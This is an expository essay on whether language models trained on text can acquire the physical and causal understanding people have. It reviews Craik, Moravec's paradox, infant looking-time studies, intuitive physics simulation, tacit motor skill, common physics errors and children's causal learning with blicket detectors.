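# Physical and causal understanding in humans and language models

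## What is the argument, and what exactly does it claim?

People can usually predict how the things around them will behave. They expect an unsupported cup to fall and a full jug to weigh more than an empty one, and they look for a cause when the lights go out. Psychologists call the physical side of this ability intuitive physics, which means predicting how objects move, fall, collide and support one another without using formal physics. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many internal connections). Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. According to a long-standing argument, human understanding of objects and causes is especially rich and comes from living and acting in the world,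 so a system that learns from text cannot acquire it.

Suppose a cat nudges a glass towards the edge of a kitchen table. A person who saw what happened next can describe how the glass tipped, fell and broke. A person who walks in just before it falls can predict this, and can also predict variations that nobody has ever put into words, such as what happens if the glass is plastic, half full and above a thick rug. Preventing the accident also requires knowing which changes would make a difference, such as moving the glass back from the edge rather than wiping the table. Catching the glass requires getting a hand to it before it hits the floor, about four-tenths of a second after it leaves a table of ordinary height.

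A person can describe a glass falling, predict that it will fall, prevent the fall, and catch the glass, which makes it easy to speak of "understanding" as a single ability. A language model can describe the fall, but it cannot catch the glass because it has no body. The dispute is mostly about predicting and preventing, and whether skill at those depends on the kind of experience that people use in catching.

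### Terms

A *world model* is an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including as a result of its own actions. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. To do this, a robot has to represent where the cup is, whether it can reach it, how to grip it without breaking it, and what would follow if it broke. Two computer scientists quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) use the term differently. Fei-Fei Li uses it for systems that learn how space, light and objects behave, while Yann LeCun reserves it for whatever lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. A system that generates convincing video might therefore count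 as a world model under Li's description but not under LeCun's.

A *causal model* represents which things cause which others, and therefore what would change if one of them were different. An *intervention* means setting something to a value from outside, rather than observing it take that value. For example, water on the floor is a sign that a glass may have broken, but pouring water on the floor doesn't break a glass.

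*Grounding* is the connection between a symbol or inner state and the thing in the world it is about, but the word has other meanings too. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) notes that AI researchers use it roughly for processing caused by sensory inputs and the environment, whereas philosophers use it for the way less fundamental things consist of more fundamental ones. Pezzulo and colleagues set a stricter condition than either and call a world model grounded only if it comes from continuous, lived interaction with the environment. No text-trained system could have a grounded world model by that definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether such a system can predict what the glass will do.

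### Craik's inner model and Moravec's paradox

The essay *What are mental models?* traces the idea that thinking uses an inner model to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as mental experiment on a diagram. The best-known form of the idea comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) observed that an engineer can know a bridge will hold a train without building one and waiting to see. The engineer translates the physical situation into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to other symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge. Craik proposed that the brain does the same with patterns of nerve activity. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to dangers before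 they arrive.

For Craik, the parts of a model relate to each other as the parts of the real process do, but the model need not look like that process. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in a way that matches the height of the water. Craik added that every model breaks down somewhere, since it differs from the original. Nothing in this account requires a body, and Craik credited calculating machines with the same power of prediction. However, the account doesn't guarantee that a model of falling objects can come from sentences about them.

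The robotics researcher Hans Moravec supplied the evolutionary part of the argument. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is a recent trick that seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it. In a later essay, he called people "veteran overachievers at perception and navigation" but very poor at longhand arithmetic.

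The paradox describes the machines of its time and is not a law. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to show the pattern. He also offers object recognition as a counterexample, since it was a standard illustration of the paradox until machine performance rose sharply around 2012 and 2013. This criticism weakens the general rule more than the original observation, because computers in 1988 did lack an infant's perception. Moravec did not think the gap was permanent. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that *Mind Children* had forecast humanlike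 performance from ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, or about 2028.

### The premises

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People's understanding of objects and causes is rich. It extends to situations they have never met, and it guides action as well as talk.
2. This understanding comes from evolution, perception and action.
3. Text does not carry it.
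4. Therefore systems that learn from text lack it.

Versions of this argument appear throughout the recent literature. Pezzulo and colleagues stress that people add language to world models they already have, while much current AI starts with a language model, to which engineers add images and movement. In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) argue that living minds build their sense of space through direct interaction with the physical world, and that a standard language model never directly represents the space its words describe. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts human imagination, which inherits physical constraints from perception and movement, with simulation in words, which does not inherit them. It cites work from 2020, several generations of models ago, as evidence that models make errors about physical causes.

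The claim that human understanding is rich would be wrong if people's predictions rested on a few rough rules that fail outside familiar cases, or if people were generally bad at telling causes from coincidences. In either case, there would be less understanding for a language model to lack. Experiments on how adults and infants judge moving objects, and on how children work out what makes a machine light up, can settle much of this.

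The claim about origins combines several sources that need separate tests. Evolution shapes a species over many generations, while perception and action shape one person over a lifetime. If very young infants already expect solid objects to behave as solid objects do, evolution explains much of that understanding, and a machine's lack of a childhood matters less than the argument implies. Magnan and Kozlowski cite evidence that people with aphantasia, who cannot form voluntary mental pictures, do as well as others at mentally rotating shapes, and that people born blind develop accurate spatial intuition through their hands and movement. So spatial understanding does not require mental pictures or sight. But a blind child still has touch and a body, and these cases don't show what would happen without either. Comparisons between learners who act and learners who only watch test the role of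 action more directly.

The claim about origins is about people, so even if it is entirely correct, it does not show that there is no other route to the same ability. Pocket calculators, for example, get sums right without the years of practice that children need. The argument therefore depends mostly on its premise about text. The strongest evidence against that premise would come from a text-only model (one trained on writing, including code, but no images, video, sound or robot data) that correctly predicts the outcome of physical situations too unusual for anyone to have described.

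Some of the proponents' own evidence casts doubt on this premise. Magnan and Kozlowski attached a small spatial component to an existing language model and trained it to link nouns with about fifty basic outlines. The system then produced accurate shapes for nouns missing from that training, such as "croissant" and "umbrella". It did so by comparing each new noun with the nouns it had already matched to shapes, so the language model must already have held some information about which things have similar forms. This is physical information, though it is far from knowledge of how a croissant falls. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) concludes instead that physical exploration supplies a geometry "that text corpora cannot supply". Its three experiments examine a model that learned from physical interaction, so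 they are good evidence about what exploration provides but much weaker evidence about what text leaves out.

### How strong is the conclusion?

"Systems that learn from text lack this understanding" can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides slide between them.

The argument can mean that physical understanding is impossible in principle without senses or a body, however much text is available. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) examines a closely related claim, that all genuine thought requires the capacity to sense. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything. It could at least do arithmetic, and he finds no convincing reason to call it impossible. If it could also read and write, it could learn a great deal about the world, because words connect their users to things. The name "Obama",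 for example, reaches a reader through a chain of causes that began partly with Obama. But Chalmers grants that a thinker without senses could not fully grasp what *red* means or know how to ride a bicycle, and that its idea of space might be only a mathematical one. He argues only against the claim that a lack of senses rules out thought. He does not argue that language models think, and he leaves other objections to that idea unanswered. Part of the narrower argument about physical understanding also still stands, since catching a falling glass seems to be a skill like riding a bicycle, although predicting the fall may require only a mathematical idea of space.

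*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that the statistics of language are enough to predict language, but argues that to understand causes, an agent must interact with its surroundings and learn how changes in its actions change them. On this view, the agent does not need a physical body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) concludes that there is good evidence tying human concepts to sensory and bodily experience, but that the evidence does not show that a disembodied system could never be generally intelligent.

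A more modest reading is that text could teach physical understanding, but a model would need far more text than a child needs experience. People seldom write down what everyone can see, so a model may have to piece together each fact about how objects behave from scattered hints. Magnan and Kozlowski partly concede this when they write that training on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) recovered far more of the world's causal structure than early critics expected. If the modest reading is right, text-only models should keep improving at physical prediction as they are trained on more text. A long plateau would be evidence against it and for the stronger claim that text can't teach physical understanding at all.

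The weakest reading is only that present systems lack physical and causal understanding. It is the easiest to test and goes out of date the fastest. The claim that text-only models can't have this understanding would be refuted by one sound success, at least for the ability tested, but no number of failures by current models could prove it.

### What "text-trained" means in 2026

The argument was developed about systems that learned only from text, and the leading models no longer fit that description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train them. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the model on narrower sets of examples and through reinforcement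 learning, in which the model tries actions and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking whether the answer is right. This is learning by trial and error, but it happens in software rather than with physical objects.

A multimodal model trains on images, and sometimes video or sound, as well as text. OpenAI's GPT-5 processes text, images and audio. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists audio, video, images and text as training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that reads detailed images and builds interactive 3D worlds. A model that produces only text may still be multimodal. Anthropic (2026), in the system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, states that the model produces only text, but the company also tested it on vision. The same document describes the training data as a mix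 of public internet material, other datasets and material generated by other models, without breaking it down into text and images. European law now requires a little more disclosure, in the form of a published summary of training content from providers of general-purpose models. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that providers use an official template to tick one of three size bands for each type of data they used, such as text, images, audio or video.

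Leading models are trained on images as well as text, which limits what tests of them can show about learning from text alone. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had a multimodal model steer a small robot towards a toy using low-resolution camera images, though the model had no training with a body. They present the result as a challenge to the view that physical understanding requires a body, and to some extent it is. It cannot show that text was enough, because the model had also learned from images. Failures by multimodal models are also hard to interpret. A model that wrongly predicts where a falling glass will land may understand falling but have misread the glass's position in the picture. If training on both text and images did not teach it about falling, text alone probably would not have either. Some critics also apply the argument to multimodal models. *Bridging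 Brains and Machines* (2025) maintains that a system that processes images and video still does not engage with its environment. This objection concerns passivity rather than text, so different evidence is needed to assess it.

The clearest test compares models that differ only in whether they trained on images. Chalmers reports an early example, comparing text-only and multimodal versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two scored about the same on standardised tests such as law school exams. Such exams barely test physical understanding, so the comparison provides little evidence about it.

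Three questions therefore need separate answers: what text alone can teach, what today's models can do after all their training, and whether they do it the way people do. For example, a model might correctly calculate when a falling glass will hit the floor using the textbook equation for free fall, which a four-year-old who lunges for the glass has never seen.

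## How rich is people's understanding of physical objects?

A four-year-old who reaches for a falling glass has spent years watching things fall and dropping them. Developmental psychologists therefore look for the start of physical understanding in the first year, before children can talk and, for part of that year, before they can pick anything up.

### What infants expect

The psychologist Jean Piaget dominated this subject for much of the twentieth century. He observed that infants under about eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they cannot represent hidden objects, and that thinking about objects grows out of acting on them. But an infant might know where the object is and lack the coordination to retrieve it.

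The violation-of-expectation method avoids this problem by measuring how long infants look. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, describe the 1985 experiment that established it. The experimenters showed infants of five and a half months a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they put a box in the screen's path. In one test event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it would have hit it. In the other, the screen swung through the full half circle as if the box were not there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in that motion. The difference disappeared when the box was outside the screen's path. Later versions found the same effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants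 who had lost interest in the moving screen quickly.

The full swing can surprise an infant only if the infant expects the box to still exist while hidden (permanence) and to block the screen (solidity). Baillargeon's *Infants' Physical World* reports signs of both expectations at two and a half months, the youngest age tested by then. For example, infants of that age looked longer when a toy mouse disappeared behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

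Expectations about support develop more slowly. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy* (Baillargeon, 2002) summarises experiments in which infants saw a hand release a box at various positions on or near a platform.

| Age | When infants expect the box to stay up |
|---|---|
| 3 months | It touches the platform anywhere, even on the side |
| 4.5 to 5.5 months | It rests on top of the platform |
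| 6.5 months | A large part of its base rests on the platform |
| 12.5 months | If the box is lopsided, more of the box is over the platform than off it |

The early rules are so crude that infants get some ordinary events wrong. At two and a half months, infants seem to expect any object behind a screen to be hidden, whatever the screen's shape. When a cylinder passed behind a screen with a large opening in the middle and a strip across the top, they looked longer if the cylinder appeared in the opening, as a real cylinder would. Baillargeon takes this as evidence that infants form rules rather than only storing what they have seen, since stored experience would not make a normal event look strange.

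Infants also learn the rules piecemeal, even when an adult would see a single fact about height. At about three and a half months, they expect a tall object behind a short screen to stick out above it, but they do not expect the same of a tall object inside a short container until about seven and a half months. They do not apply the idea to a short cover lowered over the object until about twelve months.

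Looking for more general principles, Elizabeth Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) found in *Origins of knowledge* that young infants' reasoning fits continuity (objects move along connected paths) and solidity, but not gravity or inertia. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) reported that infants of six and ten months expected a hidden moving object to follow a connected, unobstructed path, but infants of four and six months gave no sign of expecting that path to be smooth. The gravity finding is compatible with Baillargeon's support results, because a three-month-old who expects a box released in mid-air to fall has a rule about contact, which is much narrower than a general expectation about how gravity makes objects move.

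Infants of two and a half months can barely handle objects, so their first expectations about them probably don't come from handling. Baillargeon thinks it more likely that continuity and solidity are innate, although these infants have also had ten weeks of looking. A later experiment shows that infants can learn a physical fact just by watching. She and a colleague showed three pairs of demonstrations with tall and short covers to infants of nine and a half months, who normally ignore height when a cover comes down over an object. Afterwards the infants noticed when a short cover completely hid a tall object, and they still did so a day later. They learned nothing when false bottoms made all the covers equally shallow, so that the outcomes no longer made sense.

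Some other animals have such expectations too. In experiments that Margoni and colleagues review, rooks looked longer at pictures of objects floating in mid-air, stuck to the side of a base, or resting on it by only a sliver. Chimpanzees reacted to the floating and barely supported objects, but not to those stuck to the side. So if human understanding is unusual, it is probably not because of the expectations it starts from.

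### The dispute over looking time

All of this assumes that a longer look means surprise. An infant might instead look longer because a display is new or eye-catching. Paulus (2022) argues that the method relies on too many questionable assumptions and that developmental psychologists should stop using it. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool, with thousands of studies behind it.

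Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the main criticisms on pooled data from 76 studies with 1,899 infants, covering expectations about both objects and people's actions. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. This effect of 0.29 standard deviations was small but reliable, and it went in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies. Evidence that journals had favoured positive results was mixed, and the harshest correction for such bias reduced the effect to 0.17, still clearly above zero.

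The same data also bear on whether infants look longer at unexpected events only because they are new. Kunin and colleagues separated the extra time infants spent looking at merely new events from the extra time they spent looking at unexpected ones. Infants who got bored faster during the opening trials reacted more strongly to new events, but no more strongly to unexpected ones. If surprise were only a reaction to novelty, both reactions should have been stronger in these infants. This is good evidence that infants respond to something beyond visual change, though it does not show how detailed their expectations are. Margoni and colleagues, who defend the method, accept that it gives only a yes-or-no answer and cannot show that one expectation is stronger than another.

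Other measures suggest that infants understand less. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used pupil widening as a sign of surprise and found expectations about hidden objects at eighteen months but not at ten. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes a well-known error from Piaget's work, in which nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another. However, some infant behaviour other than looking fits the richer interpretation. Infants also explore objects more after seeing them do something impossible, and Perez and Feigenson (2022) argue in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* that the infants are looking for an explanation.

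Infants probably have a few real expectations about objects within months of birth, strong enough to hold their attention but often too weak to guide a search. The evidence does not show that a three-month-old "understands solidity" in the adult sense.

### A physics engine in the head

Adults can judge scenes with far more parts than those in any infant experiment. One influential explanation, which updates Craik's idea of a small-scale model, is that people have something like a video game's *physics engine*, a program that calculates how objects move by repeatedly applying simple rules of mechanics over short steps of time. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed this in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. They called it an intuitive physics engine and described it as working in three steps.

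1. From what they see, people build a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, with the positions, shapes and weights of the objects. Since perception is imprecise, this is a range of possible scenes rather than one exact scene.
2. The engine draws a scene from that range and runs it forward in time, perhaps adding a small nudge such as a breeze or a bump. It then repeats this with another scene from the range. The mechanics are only approximate.
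3. People read the answer off the results. If most of the blocks fall in most of the runs, they judge that the tower will fall.

Consider a single block that sticks out over the edge of a table. It stays up if its centre of mass is above the table and tips if it is beyond the edge. Suppose the centre of mass is really 1 cm inside the edge, and that errors in judging its position follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A simulated block falls whenever the error moves the centre of mass more than 1 cm outwards. The share of simulations in which this happens is

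share that fall = Φ(−*d* / *s*),

where *d* is the distance inside the edge, *s* is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Here it is Φ(−1), or about 16%. With the centre of mass only 0.2 cm inside the edge, the share is Φ(−0.2), or about 42%. An exact calculation would give the same answer for both blocks, since both stay up. The noisy simulations make the second block look much riskier, which is how it looks to people.

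The same arithmetic predicts illusions in which a stable tower seems likely to fall. A tower with three joints as delicate as the second block's, and independent errors at each, would fall in about 81% of simulations even though it really stands. The arithmetic also predicts that people will be inconsistent if they run only a few simulations. In about half of all sets of four simulations, the safer block would not fall at all, and in the rest it would fall at least once.

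Battaglia and colleagues tested the idea by showing 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the noisy simulations, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.64 with an exact simulation of the same towers. When the experimenters converted the ratings to yes-or-no answers, people were right 66% of the time. One delicately balanced tower stayed up, but people rated it among the least stable, as the noisy model predicted.

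Further experiments changed the question and the scene while keeping nearly all of the model's settings. When people predicted the direction in which a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of towers. When the blocks' colours showed that some were ten times heavier than others, people took the weights into account, and a version of the model that ignored weight fitted their answers noticeably worse. In the hardest test, people saw red and yellow blocks on a table, sometimes with raised obstacles at its edges, and judged which colour would mostly fall off if something bumped the table. When they didn't know the direction of the bump, their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's, but 0.68 with those of a version that ignored the obstacles.

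People did not seem to learn this during the experiment. Their answers about the towers did not improve with practice, and a separate group that never saw the outcomes gave almost the same ratings. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from how much people's answers varied that each judgement used about three to seven simulations.

These are close fits, though each experiment had only about ten people and the correlations are between averages. They show that noisy simulation predicts people's judgements, but they don't establish that people simulate. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes the older alternative, that people apply learned rules to similar-looking scenes. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall expects a half-supported plate to fall too. Battaglia and colleagues found that combinations of visible features, such as the tower's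 height and the positions of its blocks, predicted people's answers less well than simulation did.

Whether people seem to use rules or simulation to reason about physics may depend partly on the task. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics*, point out that supporters of rules have typically used simple diagrams of balance beams, while supporters of simulation have used jumbled towers to which simple rules hardly apply. They propose that people switch between the two. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* found that people who are good at one physical task tend to be good at others, which suggests a shared ability. The paper allows that this ability could consist of rules, if they are general enough to cover many kinds of scene. Either mechanism would let people understand scenes well beyond the particular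 ones they have encountered.

### Solving new puzzles

Predicting what a tower will do is easier than making something happen. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, built a computer game in which players have to get a red object into a green area. On each attempt, players can only choose one of three unfamiliar shapes and place it somewhere in the scene. The game then runs the physics while they watch, and resets the scene if the attempt fails. One level might require a catapult, and another a prop under a seesaw.

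The 94 players, recruited online, solved 81% of the levels on average and made about 4.5 attempts per level. More than two-thirds of them failed the hardest level, and everyone solved the easiest. Players tended to start with a plausible idea, abandon it if it failed badly, and fine-tune it if it nearly worked. Small changes to a level, which a careless observer might miss, affected how many attempts people needed.

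Allen and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a program that combines an intuitive physics engine with a way of choosing what to simulate. It considers placing a tool above or below an object that can move, simulates the result four times with some noise, and tries the placement in the game if the average result is good enough. If none of five placements is good enough, it tries the best so far. It then shifts its search towards placements that worked well, whether in simulation or in the game. The program needed about as many attempts as people did (4.2 on average) and mostly struggled with the same levels. Without a way of choosing which actions to simulate, a physics engine would run thousands of useless simulations.

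The players used only a screen and a mouse, so people can solve a new physical problem without touching the objects in it. But the players were adults who had touched other objects all their lives, so the experiment cannot show whether they needed that experience.

### Touch and practised skill

People cannot put all of their physical knowledge into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example, from an earlier book, was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who is tipping over stays up by steering into the fall, along a curve that depends on the angle of tilt and the speed. Hardly any cyclists can state this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

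Roland Johansson and Göran Westling (1984) had people lift a small object between finger and thumb while changing its surface between sandpaper, suede and silk. People squeezed slippery surfaces harder, and kept their grip only a little tighter than was needed to prevent a slip. When the object did begin to slip, they tightened their grip in less than a tenth of a second, too fast for deliberate thought. When their fingertips were numbed, they largely stopped adjusting their grip to the surface. So the skill depends on continuous information from the skin as well as on memory of earlier lifts.

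People can even apply the right force to an object while saying something wrong about its weight. When two boxes weigh the same but differ in size, the smaller one feels heavier. In *Independence of perceptual and sensorimotor predictions in the size–weight illusion* (Flanagan and Beltzner, 2000), people repeatedly lifted such a pair. At first they used too much force on the large box and too little on the small one. With repetition, they learned to apply the right fingertip force to both, but still reported that the small box was heavier. Their spoken reports alone would not show the correct knowledge in their movements.

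This part of human understanding fits the argument best because it is rich, it comes from action, and people mostly don't put it into words. It is also fairly specific, and helps more with catching a glass than with predicting its fall.

### Where people go wrong

But studies have long found errors in people's understanding of how objects move. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it came out. The ball goes straight because nothing is left to bend its path, but many students drew it continuing to curve. McCloskey concluded that people hold a mistaken theory of motion, similar to medieval ideas of impetus, in which the tube gives the ball a curving tendency that gradually wears off. He also asked students to drop a ball onto a target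 while walking. Despite a lifetime of dropping things, many let go directly above the target, so the ball landed beyond it.

The replies to this work are fairly convincing. Battaglia and colleagues note that most participants in the early studies usually answered correctly, and that people are often very accurate when they see real motion or have to act. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, found that people who made the tube error tended to answer correctly when asked about water coming out of a curved hose. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* concludes from later work that such errors come partly from how experimenters pose the task, and that people's predictions are nearly optimal for most purposes. This conclusion seems too generous, given the students who missed the target. But the hose result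 suggests that many people have the right expectation and fail to use it when faced with an unfamiliar diagram.

A newer finding is harder to reconcile with the theory of simulation. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely a single event was, and how likely that event was together with a second one. People consistently rated the pair as more likely than the single event, which is a logical error. Someone who judges likelihood by counting simulations should not make this error, because if a ball hits a block in six runs out of ten, it can hit the block and then knock over a post in at most six.

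Bass, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* that people save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant. People include the post in their simulation when a question mentions it, so they run different simulations for the two questions. Their model reproduced the error well. On this account, people do simulate the scene, but they don't consult one complete and consistent model of it.

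The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue more broadly that the simulation theory is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because people reach many physical conclusions that simulation would handle badly. For example, anyone can tell that gravel in a sealed jar will stay there however much someone shakes it. A physics engine would have to assign a shape and position to every stone and then compute thousands of collisions, and no number of runs would show that the gravel can never get out. The theory is too strong because people make large, systematic mistakes that a good physics engine would not make. Davis and Marcus conclude that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning.

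Supporters of simulation have conceded some of this. Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people fall back on rules of thumb when simulation would take too long, and Smith and colleagues include this switching in their proposed theory. Others have extended simulation to new materials. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* treats a liquid as a collection of particles, but leaves open whether people turn to looser, qualitative reasoning when the computation becomes too demanding. The gravel example is evidence against simulation as a complete theory, but not against people having a rich understanding of objects, since knowing that the gravel stays in the jar is itself general physical understanding.

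People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms. Most people can predict what a toilet will do when they press the handle but cannot say why it stops filling. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, explain step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. Their ratings dropped because trying to explain the devices had revealed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People's ratings of their knowledge of simple facts or familiar procedures, such as recipes, did not drop in this way.

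The premise that human understanding is rich is therefore only partly right. People make good short-range predictions about solid objects in scenes they have never seen, and they can use those predictions to plan. They do even better when they act with their hands. Their understanding is patchy when a problem is presented as an abstract diagram or requires an explanation, and their judgements are not always consistent.

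### The standard for a fair comparison

Any claim that a machine lacks this understanding should compare it with people's measured performance on the same items, rather than with perfect physics. People were right about 66% of Battaglia's towers, which were harder to judge than most everyday scenes. A model with the same score would fail a test of accurate physics but would match human performance. The comparison should also use ordinary people, since a physics graduate would do unusually well on the curved tube problem.

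People and models also have to be tested under the same conditions. Players of Allen's game could move on from a level after two minutes, and until then they could watch each failure and try again. A model that gets one attempt and doesn't see the result is taking a different test. Results from one format also don't automatically carry over to another, because a written description of a curved tube may bring out errors that a moving picture would prevent, in people and perhaps in machines. Prediction and handling need separate scores, because the lifters in the size–weight experiment would have failed a test of prediction but passed a test of handling.

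Accuracy and likeness to people also need separate scores. Researchers can measure accuracy against what really happens and likeness against the pattern of human mistakes. If a model predicted that the delicately balanced tower would stand, its prediction would be correct but would differ from that of almost everyone who saw the tower.

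## How do people learn causes, and do other animals do the same?

People can see that a glass on the edge of a table may fall, but they can't tell by looking which of two unfamiliar switches works a lamp. They need evidence about what happens when each switch changes, and that evidence can mislead. If someone always flips both switches together, the lamp will change whenever either switch does, even if only one of them works it.

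Children start to solve problems about cause and effect long before they go to school. According to the argument about language models, people gain this ability by living and acting in the world. But other animals do that too, so if it were enough, they should understand causes about as well as people do.

### The blicket detector

The standard test uses a *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up for certain objects or combinations of objects. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in *Detecting blickets* (2000). They gave the objects that set it off the made-up name "blickets" and asked children aged two to four which other objects were blickets. An experimenter secretly controls the machine, so children can't use appearance or experience with other machines to tell whether an object will set it off.

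In a follow-up by Gopnik, Sobel and colleagues (2001), three- and four-year-olds watched these four trials.

| Trial | On the machine | Does it light up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes |
| 2 | B | No |
| 3 | A and B | Yes |
| 4 | A and B | Yes |

A lit up the machine with or without B, and B did nothing by itself, so A was the real cause. The machine did light up in two of the three trials with B on it, and a child who only counted those trials would think B a fairly good cause. The children called A a blicket 96% of the time and B only 41% of the time. Some of that 41% may come from very young children's tendency to answer yes to everything.

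A comparison sequence kept the totals the same but tested A and B separately, which ruled out A as the cause of B's successes. A worked three times out of three, while B failed once and then worked twice. This time the children called B a blicket 81.5% of the time, so they were not just counting successes.

The children might still have been linking a word with a light, without thinking that the object made the machine go. To check this, the experimenters showed other children that B did nothing and that A started the machine. They then put B next to A while the machine kept running and asked, "Can you make it stop?" Children removed only A 75% of the time. They had never seen anyone stop the machine by taking an object away, so they had worked out this new action from the events they watched.

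Children also change their minds about an object when it isn't there. In another experiment, A and B together set off the machine twice, and then the experimenter tried A alone. Children always called B a blicket if A failed, but only 31% of the time if A worked, because A was then enough to explain what they had seen. Later versions of the theory that children learn by association can account for this, but the simplest versions can't, because they change the strength of a link only when the object is present.

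*Screening off* means dismissing an object as a cause because it works only alongside a known cause. According to *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*, most children can do this at 19 months. By 24 months, most can also infer that an object is a blicket when the object that was next to it fails.

### Children's own experiments

In all of these studies, an adult chose the evidence. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) looked at what children choose for themselves, using a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some preschoolers only saw the levers pressed together, so they couldn't tell which lever raised which toy. When the experimenters then offered them a new box, these children tended to keep playing with the old one. Children who had seen the levers work separately preferred the new box.

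Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) found that preschoolers can also design a test. The children first learned either that every bead set off a machine or that only some did, and then received two beads stuck firmly together. Children who had learned that only some beads worked were more likely to hold the pair so that just one bead touched the machine, though nobody had shown them how to do this.

Working out how the parts of a device affect each other is harder. Suppose a switch sets two gears turning. The switch may turn the first gear, which then turns the second, or it may drive each gear separately. If the first gear turns the second, removing the first stops the second, but the first keeps turning when the second is removed. If the switch drives them separately, either gear turns without the other. Schulz and colleagues report in *Preschool children learn causal structure from conditional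 interventions* that preschoolers could use this kind of evidence to tell such arrangements apart, and could predict from an arrangement what would happen when a gear was removed. Their free play also produced enough evidence to solve the problem.

Children also learn general rules about how machines work. Lucas and colleagues (2014) showed some four-year-olds and adults a machine that needed two blickets at once, and others a machine that needed only one. Everyone then saw new objects. Object D repeatedly failed to set off the machine by itself, but D and object F together set it off. If one blicket is enough, F must be the blicket, but if the machine needs two, D is a blicket as well. After seeing a machine that needed two, children usually concluded that D was a blicket, while adults tended to conclude that only F was.

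Adults probably did worse because they have stronger expectations. In everyday life one switch usually turns on one lamp, so expecting this saves time. The result is good evidence that children are more open to unusual rules, but weaker evidence that they reason better. It also makes adults an imperfect standard for judging language models on such rules.

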